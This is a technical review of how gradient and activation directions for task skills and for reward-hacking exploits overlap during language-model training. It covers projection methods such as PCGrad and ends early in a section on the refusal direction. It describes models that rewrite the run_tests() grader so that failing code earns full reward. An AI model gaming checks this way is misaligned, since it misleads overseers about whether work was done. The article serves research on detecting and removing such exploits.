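# Measuring the overlap between task-learning and exploit-learning directions during training

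## What overlap between two training directions means and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want. A model can raise its score by getting better at the task or by using a trick to score well without doing the task, and a training run can teach both at once. Developers would like to remove the trick while keeping the improvement at the task.

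Whether an exploit can be separated from a task skill, meaning removed or prevented while the skill survives, depends partly on geometry. Training moves a model's parameters in some direction. If the direction that improves task performance differs from the one that installs the exploit, blocking the exploit should leave the skill mostly intact. If the two directions nearly coincide, blocking the exploit should weaken the skill. Researchers therefore measure the overlap between the directions as evidence of whether the behaviors can be separated. If separating them does reduce capability, the behaviors are entangled, whatever the measured overlap. For a single small training step, a little algebra is enough to infer the loss of capability from the overlap, but for a whole training run the inference is more speculative.

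### Reward hacking in a coding task

The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is performance on the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant.

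Researchers disagree about how poor true performance must be to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the optimized policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a driving agent. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any policy that exploits loopholes in the proxy instead of solving the task. Its training curves show the milder pattern, with training accuracy climbing steeply while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. The broader definition is better suited to studying how to separate task learning from exploit learning, because a model whose true performance has only stalled has still learned something that people will want to remove. Under that definition, an exploit, or hack, is a behavior that earns reward without doing the intended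 task. Reward hacking is the learning of exploits, so that measured reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls.

In a clean example from *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming problems. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 only if it passed every unit test. The models could also rewrite `run_tests()`, the function that checked their work, though no prompt told them to. A correct solution earned 3.5, and so did a wrong solution if the model replaced the assertions in `run_tests()` with print statements, which cannot fail.

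The training algorithm can't distinguish a correct solution from a hack that earns the same reward. Wu and Tang used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses, called rollouts. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four contains a correct solution, a rewritten grader and two honest failures that compile. The rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 2, and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because the correct solution and the hack get the same advantage, the update blends the direction that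 promotes solving with the direction that promotes cheating.

### Gradients, activation directions and weight updates

"Direction" refers to three different mathematical objects in this literature. One is the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which an objective rises fastest at the current parameters. It has one number for each model parameter. The objective can be the average reward over a dataset or the probability of a single response. Wang and colleagues compute a separate gradient for each prompt-response pair and treat it as a fingerprint of how the model arrived at that response.

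An activation direction is a vector in a much smaller space. For every token a model reads, each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that were as alike as possible except that one expressed a tendency toward easy, illegitimate solutions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences over 60 pairs. They call this average the shortcut direction. A new hidden state's inner product with the shortcut direction is its shortcut score. The score correctly ranked the two sentences in all 20 further pairs. None of the sentences was about programming, so the direction could not simply reflect coding vocabulary.

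A weight update, or task vector, is the weights after training minus the weights before. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as ΔW = W − W₀ for each weight matrix. Under plain gradient descent, it equals the sum of all the steps taken, so it shows where the run ended up, while the gradient at any one moment shows only the direction of the next step.

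A cosine between a gradient and an activation direction is undefined, because the two vectors do not have the same number of entries. Weight updates do have a link to activations, though. If a layer receives hidden state h, then adding ΔW to its weight matrix changes its output by ΔW h. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks that change into simple pieces. It writes any matrix as a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

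in which the v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the u's are too, and the singular values σ get smaller along the sum. Each piece takes the component of the input along its v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that amount of u to the output. Keeping the few pieces with the largest σ gives a short list of directions that carries most of the update. Deng and colleagues work with the leading u's, the directions in which a training run has most changed a layer's output.

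Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a small number of parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes freezing the original matrix W₀ and training two narrow matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. The shared inner dimension r is the rank. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288. For a square matrix of that size, B and A at rank 2 hold about 49,000 trainable numbers, against 151 million in the full matrix. BA has at most r nonzero singular values, which makes LoRA updates easier to analyze. Because only A and B are trained, the gradients in these experiments are taken with respect to A and B, which matters when measuring angles between gradients.

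### Cosine, subspace overlap and their chance levels

For two vectors a and b the standard measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

Intuition about angles from two or three dimensions can mislead when interpreting a cosine in high dimensions, where almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes this precise by showing that the angle between two random directions in d dimensions concentrates at 90 degrees, and that its deviation from 90 degrees, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√d around zero, which is 0.014 for hidden states with 5,120 entries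 and about 0.00003 for a billion parameters. A cosine of 0.05 is three or four standard deviations from zero for the hidden states and more than a thousand for the parameters.

Often the thing to compare is a set of directions, such as the top k left singular vectors of two weight updates. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one set, and R a matrix with m such columns for the other. The subspace overlap is

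overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m),

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, so that ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Each entry of QᵀR is the cosine between one basis vector of Q and one of R. The score is 0 when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 when the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger. Hu and colleagues used it to compare a rank-8 with a rank-64 adapter trained on the same model. The leading singular direction was largely common to both, with a similarity above 0.5, and most of the others were not, which suggested that the extra ranks had mostly picked up noise.

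Two random subspaces of ranks k and m in a d-dimensional space have an average overlap equal to the larger rank divided by d, because each of the k × m squared cosines averages 1/d and their sum is divided by the smaller rank. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared rank-4 subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional hidden state and measured an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. For two 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space, however, the chance level is 0.5. An overlap of 0.5 can even be below chance. A floor and a wall that meet at a right angle have this overlap because they share one of their two dimensions, but random planes in three-dimensional space have an average overlap of two thirds.

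At rank 1, the overlap is the square of the cosine, so two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 have an overlap of 0.36. Squaring also removes the sign, so two updates that point in exactly opposite directions have an overlap of 1, the maximum.

A random baseline is easy to beat. Beating it can show that two directions share something, but not that what they share is specific to an exploit. Nadaf measured the cosine between a 14-billion-parameter model's first training step on various texts and the direction that makes misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. Insecure code, which is known to cause such misalignment, gave 0.0192, while a random direction gave 0.0000029. But harmless chat data gave 0.0233, and a scrambled control, which kept the insecure code but destroyed its relation to the prompts, gave 0.0316. Every direction built from real text landed near 0.02. A difference did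 remain in a paired comparison, where the same code framed as insecure and then as teaching material differed by about 7% of that common level. Testing whether an overlap is specific to an exploit therefore requires other real training directions as the baseline.

### What overlap costs at a single step

Let T be the task objective and E the exploit objective, for instance the expected share of rollouts that tamper with the grader. Write a for the gradient of T and b for the gradient of E, both at the current parameters θ. A plain gradient step on the task moves the parameters to θ + ηa, where η is a small step size. To first order,

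change in T ≈ η a·a = η‖a‖²,

change in E ≈ η a·b.

So training on the task alone teaches the exploit whenever a·b is positive. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same approximation, which has an error of order η², to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on a test example.

Now block the exploit by subtracting from a its component along b:

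a′ = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b.

Since a′·b = 0, a step along a′ does not change E to first order. The gain on the task is η a·a′ = η‖a‖²(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine of the angle between a and b, so the projected step keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of the original gain.

Take a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3). The inner product is 6 and both lengths are √10, so the cosine is 0.6. The projected gradient is (3, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 3) = (2.4, −0.8). Its inner product with b is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Its inner product with a is 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4, against 10 before, so 64% of the task gain survives. The loss grows slowly at first and then very fast:

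| Cosine between task and exploit gradients | Task gain kept per step | Steps needed to match one unprojected step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 |

The last column matters because the formula gives a rate of progress, and a run that progresses at 64% of the normal speed can go on for longer. Taken literally, the formula implies that separation is slow at high overlap and impossible only at a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. If separation fails at a moderate cosine, the cause must be something the formula leaves out. For example, the model may have already learned all the task skill it can reach without the exploit, or the gradients may change direction as the parameters change.

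When a subspace of exploit directions replaces b, the projection subtracts the part of a that lies in that subspace. The fraction kept is the share of a's squared length that lies outside the subspace, which researchers often call the energy. For a gradient, the fraction of energy kept equals the fraction of task gain kept, but for a finished weight update the two can differ. Ponkshe and colleagues found that projections that kept equal energy preserved quite different amounts of skill.

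The lengths of the two gradients matter as well as the angle between them. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) lists the inner product (Grad-Dot) and the cosine (Grad-Cos) as separate methods for judging how training examples affect a model. The cosine determines how much of a step is lost when the exploit direction is projected out. The inner product measures how much of the exploit the step teaches, and it can be negligible at a high cosine if b is short. This is normally the case early in reinforcement learning, because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. An exploit that the model tries once in ten thousand rollouts therefore has a very short gradient, whatever its direction. At the same angle, the exploit becomes a much bigger problem once the model tries it often.

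Whether a negative cosine is a problem depends on whether both objectives are wanted. In multi-task learning they are, and a negative cosine means that progress on one task undoes progress on the other. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) uses the common definition that two task gradients conflict if and only if their cosine is strictly negative. Gradient surgery, a family of methods that subtract the conflicting component, acts in exactly those cases. When the second objective is an exploit, a positive cosine is the problem, and a negative one is desirable because learning the task then unlearns the exploit. The quantity 1 − cos² is the same for both signs. The sign of the cosine also depends on how an experiment defines its second objective, since "harmful answers become more likely" and "refusals become more likely" can describe much the same change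 with the sign reversed.

### Cosines depend on units, and optimizers change the units

The cosine between two gradients depends on the units of the parameters, because each entry of a gradient is the change in the objective per unit of one parameter. If we measure the second parameter in units a tenth the size, such as millimeters instead of centimeters, its entry in each gradient drops to a tenth. The model and both objectives stay the same, but a = (3, 1) becomes (3, 0.1) and b = (1, 3) becomes (1, 0.3). The inner product is now 3.03 and the lengths are about 3.00 and 1.04, so the cosine rises from 0.6 to about 0.97. By the formula, the share of the task gain that remains after a projection drops from 64% to under 7%.

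The cosine between two gradients depends on the units chosen for the network's parameters, and nothing in the network determines which units are right. In LoRA, for example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged, so the model behaves identically. But the gradient with respect to A doubles and the gradient with respect to B halves, which generally changes a cosine computed over all the entries.

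How overlap should be measured also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a standard choice for training language models, divides each parameter's step by a running root-mean-square of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with habitually large gradients take relatively smaller steps. In *MAdam*, Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) analyzed how this rescaling affects objectives that share a model. In the notation above, and leaving momentum aside, an Adam step on the task changes the exploit by about η b·(M⁻¹a), where M is the diagonal matrix of those root-mean-squares. The relevant cosine is therefore between M^(−1/2)a and M^(−1/2)b, the two gradients in Adam's units. The rescaling cannot reverse the sign of a step's effect on its own objective, because a·(M⁻¹a) is always positive, but it can reverse the sign of the effect on a second objective. Liu and colleagues showed this on a synthetic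 two-task problem, where Adam increased a loss that the unscaled step would have reduced. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) analyzes update directions through their cosines with task gradients, and excludes Adam from its geometric model because the rescaling distorts the space.

The flip can be reproduced with a small example at the start of training. As Nadaf points out, the first Adam step is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 for every parameter. Let the task gradient be (3, 1) and the exploit gradient (1, −2). Their inner product is +1, so a plain gradient step strengthens the exploit. Adam's first step is (1, 1), whose inner product with (1, −2) is −1, so it weakens the exploit. Adam also changes the effect of projection. In the earlier example, the projected gradient was (2.4, −0.8), which Adam turns into (1, −1). That step weakens the exploit instead of leaving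 it unchanged, and it keeps half of the task gain from an unprojected Adam step, rather than the 64% given by the formula. Restoring the guarantee requires projecting Adam's output step instead of the gradient.

GRPO adds another distortion. It reuses rollouts for several updates, and a clipping rule can drop a token from an update when the model's probability for that token has drifted too far from its value at sampling time. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the leading singular subspaces of layer gradients and argues that clipping can rotate the update even when its size hardly changes. The cosine between two raw gradients may therefore differ from the cosine between the updates actually applied to the model.

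### One step, a whole run, and causation

Everything so far concerns one point in parameter space. Both gradients change slightly after each step, and curvature can change them a lot over hundreds of steps. To account for this, we can add up the inner products along the path. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* does this for pairs of examples with a method called TracIn, which weights each step by its step size. Researchers usually save the model only occasionally and sum over those checkpoints, which can make the estimate less accurate, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The sum could miss most of a large contribution from an exploit that the model discovers between two checkpoints.

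Nadaf gives the most direct evidence on how well first-step overlap predicts the outcome of training. The first-step inner products were good predictors of how far fine-tuning eventually moved the model toward misaligned answers on each cluster of prompts, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation held out to step 375. But the correlation mostly reflected how much more easily the model's answers shift on some prompts than on others, whatever the training data, and the teaching-material control moved the average in the same direction. The inner products were much less useful for predicting which dataset would cause misalignment. Nadaf also measured the finished weight updates of three published models that are broadly misaligned. Their overlap with the misalignment direction was five to seven times weaker than that of a single first step on insecure code, and weaker than that of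 a first step on harmless chat. A ranking by overlap would therefore have put the misaligned models last, although the comparison is loose because they had trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

A larger set of experiments in multi-task learning gives a similar reason for caution. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* measured the share of gradient pairs that conflicted in each epoch of training, and found that conflict did not correlate well with model performance.

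Summing over a run does not show whether the exploit depends on a given direction. Two behaviors can share a direction because both use it, or because something else, such as writing fluent text, moves along it in every run. Researchers can test for dependence by intervening with a projection. If the columns of Q form an orthonormal basis for a subspace, QQᵀ keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, and I − QQᵀ keeps only the part outside. Researchers apply the projection, measure how both behaviors change, and repeat the test with a random subspace of the same rank to check whether deleting any few directions would cause the same damage.

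Nadaf ran this test on the shared subspace with the overlap of 0.513. Projecting it out of the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal rank had no effect. Adding the subspace to a model that had never seen the bad data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without it. An overlap score does not predict which of these two projections will work. The misalignment did depend on the subspace, but projecting the subspace out of the hidden states did not separate the misalignment from the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning data taught, because it eliminated both.

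## Conflicting gradients in multi-task learning

In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks at once, such as labeling the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Sharing a network improves performance on some tasks but worsens it on others, compared with training on each task alone. Researchers first used the cosine between two tasks' gradients as a diagnostic, to decide whether the tasks were related or whether an auxiliary task was worth including. In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, researchers projected each new gradient so that it would not undo earlier learning. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combined the two ideas in a method called PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), which checks the cosines at every training step and projects the gradients when a cosine is negative.

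### How PCGrad works

Each step begins with a batch of examples from several tasks. PCGrad then does the following:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each task.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If the cosine between gᵢ and another task's original gradient gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ. Otherwise leave gᵢ alone.
3. Add up the resulting gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer.

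The subtraction projects gᵢ onto the normal plane of gⱼ, the set of directions perpendicular to gⱼ. Others have since used the same projection to protect a model's safety training during fine-tuning.

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 3), with gradients pointing toward improvement, as before. Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is −0.71. Ordinary training follows the sum, (−2, 3), whose inner product with g₁ is −2, so task 1 gets worse. PCGrad changes g₁ to (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ to (0, 3). Their sum, (0.5, 3.5), improves task 1 at a rate of 0.5 and task 2 at a rate of 9. Each rate is half of what the task would get by following its own gradient alone. With two conflicting tasks, PCGrad always preserves a fraction 1 − cos² of that rate for each task.

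Task 2 would have improved at a rate of 15 under ordinary training, so PCGrad helps task 1 by slowing task 2. The combined rate of improvement falls from 13 to 9.5. The combined rate can also rise. For two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5, it goes from 1 to 1.5, but only because PCGrad's update is 1.5 times as long. For small steps of equal length, no update improves the combined objective faster than the plain sum of the gradients.

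### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is harmless on its own but does damage when it coincides with two other conditions. They call all three together the "tragic triad". The second condition is that one gradient is much larger than the other, so one task dominates the sum. The third is high curvature, which makes the linear estimate of a step's effect unreliable, so the dominant task gains less than expected and the other task loses more.

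"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" measures how similar the gradients' lengths are by 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for equal lengths and 0.45 in the example. One of its theorems gives conditions under which a PCGrad step is guaranteed to reach a lower combined loss than an ordinary step. The cosine between the gradients must be at most the negative of this similarity, which is true in the example. The curvature must also exceed a fraction (1 − cos²)‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖² of its maximum, L, which is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. That fraction is 0.96 in the example, so the curvature must be close to L. Even if the curvature equals L, the step size must be at least 52/L.

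The convergence theorem applies when both losses are convex and the step size is at most 1/L. PCGrad then reaches the best combined loss unless it stops early at a point where the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1, which makes both projected gradients zero. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. The theorem that guarantees an advantage requires a step size of at least 2/L, so the two theorems never apply at the same step size. Both give only sufficient conditions, so PCGrad could help where neither applies, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments.

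PCGrad's results looked strong. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset that Yu and colleagues divided into 20 classification tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks. Adding PCGrad to a routing network, which sends different tasks through different modules, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA, a rival method.

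The gains were largest in reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A shared agent trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one, while a shared agent trained without it learned fewer than half of the tasks in each. Independent agents eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger. Yu and colleagues also tried applying only PCGrad's change to the gradient's direction or only its change to the gradient's length. Both did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse.

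### Gradient Vaccine and the target of zero

Translation can test whether gradient cosines track how closely tasks are related, because linguists already know which languages are related. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) trained a 375-million-parameter model to translate between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the cosines between the language pairs' gradients, using the same 3,000 sentences in every language to control for content. The cosines clustered by language family, with the Slavic languages forming a group inside a larger European one. When they trained English-to-French together with one other language at a time, French translation was better when the other language's gradients were more similar to those for French.

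A single cosine for the whole model did not show much of the variation between layers. During training, the French and Hindi gradients went from aligned to conflicting in the first layer of the decoder, which produces the translation, and from conflicting to aligned in the first layer of the encoder, which processes the source sentence.

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues objected that PCGrad has an implicit target of zero for every pair of tasks. It raises a negative cosine to zero and ignores a positive one, even if the cosine is unusually low for two languages as close as French and Spanish. Their method, Gradient Vaccine, sets a separate target τ for each pair and layer, based on a running average of past cosines. If the current cosine φ is below the target, it replaces gᵢ with

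gᵢ + (‖gᵢ‖ / ‖gⱼ‖) (τ√(1 − φ²) / √(1 − τ²) − φ) gⱼ,

which has a cosine of exactly τ with gⱼ. Setting τ to zero gives PCGrad.

The improvements in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, were modest. For translation out of English, the average score across four language pairs was 22.48 with ordinary joint training, 22.65 with PCGrad and 22.99 with a fixed-target version of Gradient Vaccine. For translation into English, the averages were 25.61, 25.79 and 25.85.

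### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Two papers in 2022 found that gradient surgery lost most of its advantage when the baseline was properly tuned. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several other specialized optimizers with adding up the task losses. They trained the summed loss with the regularization and stabilization standard in single-task training, and chose models on validation data before reporting test results. They note that several earlier papers, including the PCGrad paper, had reported validation results.

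None of the specialized methods consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50-task version of Meta-World, but the difference was not significant. The plain sum needs only one backward pass per step, while PCGrad needs a gradient for each task. With PCGrad, an epoch on CelebA took about 35 times as long, and a 50-task Meta-World run took more than a week instead of about 15 hours.

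Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weights on the task losses at every step. In the example above, the PCGrad update (0.5, 3.5) equals 4g₁ + 1.17g₂, which is also the update from an ordinary step with those weights. They suggest that PCGrad's benefits come from regularization, partly because it can stop before it has fully minimized the training loss. When they removed explicit regularization on CelebA, the plain sum and most of its competitors quickly drove every task's training loss toward its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks, and the main difficulty was overfitting.

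If PCGrad only changes the task weights, a good set of fixed weights might do as well. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* by training translation models on pairs of tasks such as English-to-French and English-to-Chinese. They used small models to make interference worse. For each pair, they trained 54 models with fixed weights, covering nine mixing ratios and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two tasks. PCGrad and the other specialized methods reached the same trade-off curve, and in most runs the weights they implied barely changed during training. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, the best fixed mixture beat all the specialized methods on held-out text.

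On CelebA, Xin and colleagues measured a test error of 9.23% for fixed weights and 9.35% for PCGrad. Published figures for PCGrad ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%. Xin and colleagues attribute much of this variation in published results to tuning. In their translation experiments, a coarse search over three learning rates added six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with several seeds would not reveal an undertuned baseline. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still cites both critiques as the main case against merging gradients in this way.

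### Whether conflict predicts performance

PCGrad's failure doesn't show that conflict is harmless, since conflict might do harm that PCGrad cannot repair. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested directly whether conflict hurts performance. They chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100, trained each with many random sets of other tasks, and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient. More conflict was associated with worse optimization, including sharper minima and noisier gradients, but had almost no correlation with the target's test accuracy. When the target task was classifying fish, the set of other tasks with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

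The apparent conflict with the translation results may arise because the two settings differ in what limits performance. Each CIFAR-100 task has only about 2,500 examples, so a network can fit them all and still do badly on new images. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues had billions of sentence pairs, and with that much data, faster optimization usually means better translation. If this explanation is right, a gradient cosine is better evidence about what a model will learn on its training prompts than about how it will behave on new ones. For exploits, it would be more informative about cheating during training than about cheating after deployment.

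Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, measured gradients while pretraining large language models of 750 million and 1 billion parameters on several text domains or languages. The cosines between different tasks' gradients started high and declined, but seldom fell below −0.1. PCGrad therefore changed the gradients little and performed about as well as simple mixing. Li and colleagues got better results by adjusting the data mixture according to the size and noise of each task's gradient. Gradient size is not a dependable guide in reinforcement learning, however, where *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that tasks with larger gradients did not have correspondingly larger learning gains.

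In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math, science, logic and coding, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, cut its logic score from 31% to 9%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 43%. The cosine similarity between weight updates for different tasks had a magnitude of at least 0.1 under supervised fine-tuning but only about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning, which is no larger than expected between random directions in a model of this size.

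The outcome fits the diagnosis, but the supervised updates were also more than 200 times larger, and a larger update disturbs other tasks more at the same angle. The near-zero cosines also did not indicate how much the tasks helped one another. Reinforcement learning on math alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%.

Other combinations of tasks do conflict under reinforcement learning. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflicts between math, scored by checking answers, and open-ended chat, scored with a learned reward model. Applying PCGrad separately within each module of the network improved average scores on math, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model, compared with ordinary mixing. It also worked better than applying PCGrad to the whole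 gradient. This is the best evidence that gradient surgery can help language models. The critics' concern about tuning still applies, though, because Cai, Liang and colleagues tried three ratios of math to chat data but took most of their other settings from earlier papers.

The same experiments also show that two tasks can affect each other unequally, which a cosine cannot express. Training on math first left the Qwen model 9.6 points behind a chat-only model on chat, while training on chat first left it only 1.3 points behind a math-only model on math. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, found even stronger asymmetries in hundreds of fine-tuning runs, where one task could help another that hurt it in return. For small plain gradient steps of equal size, the two tasks' effects on each other must be equal, because a·b = b·a, so the asymmetry has to come from what the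 single-step approximation leaves out.

It is also unclear how much a positive cosine reflects shared skills. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. After correcting for noise, they found gradient cosines near 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, and near zero between different formats of the same benchmark. A correct program and a program that cheats have the same format, so their gradients could overlap substantially even if solving and cheating draw on quite different skills.

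The choice of examples also affects how well gradient similarity reflects the relationships between tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between gradient similarity and measured task relationships in molecular property prediction when every task used the same molecules. The correlation fell steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules. A comparison of task and exploit gradients is therefore more trustworthy if both are computed on the same prompts with the same output format.

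### When one of the objectives is an exploit

The projection in PCGrad works as well for exploits as for tasks, but the rule for when to apply it does not, because PCGrad projects only when the cosine between two gradients is negative. In the earlier example, the task gradient a = (3, 1) and the exploit gradient b = (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, so PCGrad would leave both unchanged, and a step along a would still strengthen the exploit. Gradient Vaccine could make this worse, since with a target cosine above 0.6 it would add more of b to a.

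Reversing the exploit objective solves this. The gradient for avoiding the exploit is −b, which has a cosine of −0.6 with a, so PCGrad now detects a conflict. It projects a to (2.4, −0.8) and −b to (0.8, −2.4), and adds them to get (3.2, −3.2). The task improves at 64% of its original rate, and the exploit becomes less likely.

The projected task gradient, (2.4, −0.8), equals a − 0.6b. Training on the task reward minus a penalty of 0.6 times the exploit rate would give the same gradient at that step. The 2022 critiques therefore apply here too. To show that projection is useful against exploits, researchers would have to compare it with a fixed penalty whose weight they had tuned just as carefully.

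Both methods need to know b, and this is where the comparison with multi-task learning breaks down. Multi-task data comes with task labels, so anyone willing to pay for the extra computation can get a gradient for each task. In ordinary reward training, the only label is the reward, which can be identical for a solution and a hack. For the group of four LeetCode rollouts described earlier, the GRPO gradient is

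¼ (s_solve + s_hack − s_fail,1 − s_fail,2),

where each s is the gradient of the log-probability of one rollout. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so any component common to all the rollouts cancels. That may remove some of the overlap due to format, but it can't separate the solution from the hack, because both have a positive sign.

The summed gradient also doesn't determine the task and exploit gradients that produced it. A sum of (4, 4) could be (3, 1) + (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6, (4, 0) + (0, 4), with a cosine of 0, or (2, 2) + (2, 2), with a cosine of 1. The same update could therefore come from an exploit that is easy to separate by projection or one that is impossible to separate that way.

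Gradients from different prompts can also conflict under a single objective. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model for succeeding at least once in k attempts. Such training can reduce the model's success rate on a single attempt if the objective gives extra weight to prompts whose updates hurt performance on others. Monitoring the total gradient would not reveal which prompts were responsible.

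Separate backward passes can provide a gradient for each rollout, but they don't show which rollouts contain hacks. A single rollout might contain both a serious attempt at the problem and a rewritten test function, and its gradient would then mix the two. To find an exploit direction, researchers need information that the reward doesn't provide, such as labels from a detector, contrasting texts like Wu and Tang's sentence pairs, or patterns among the gradients of individual rollouts.

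## The refusal direction in a model's activations

Contrasting texts make it easy to find directions in a model's activations, and the best-known direction found this way is the one for refusal. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Researchers have measured a direction for this behavior, tested it by intervention and followed it through further training. Their work shows how much we can conclude from a clean direction, which is also a question for exploit directions.

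### How refusal came to be read as one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and token position they then computed a difference of means,

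r = (mean hidden state on harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state on harmless instructions).

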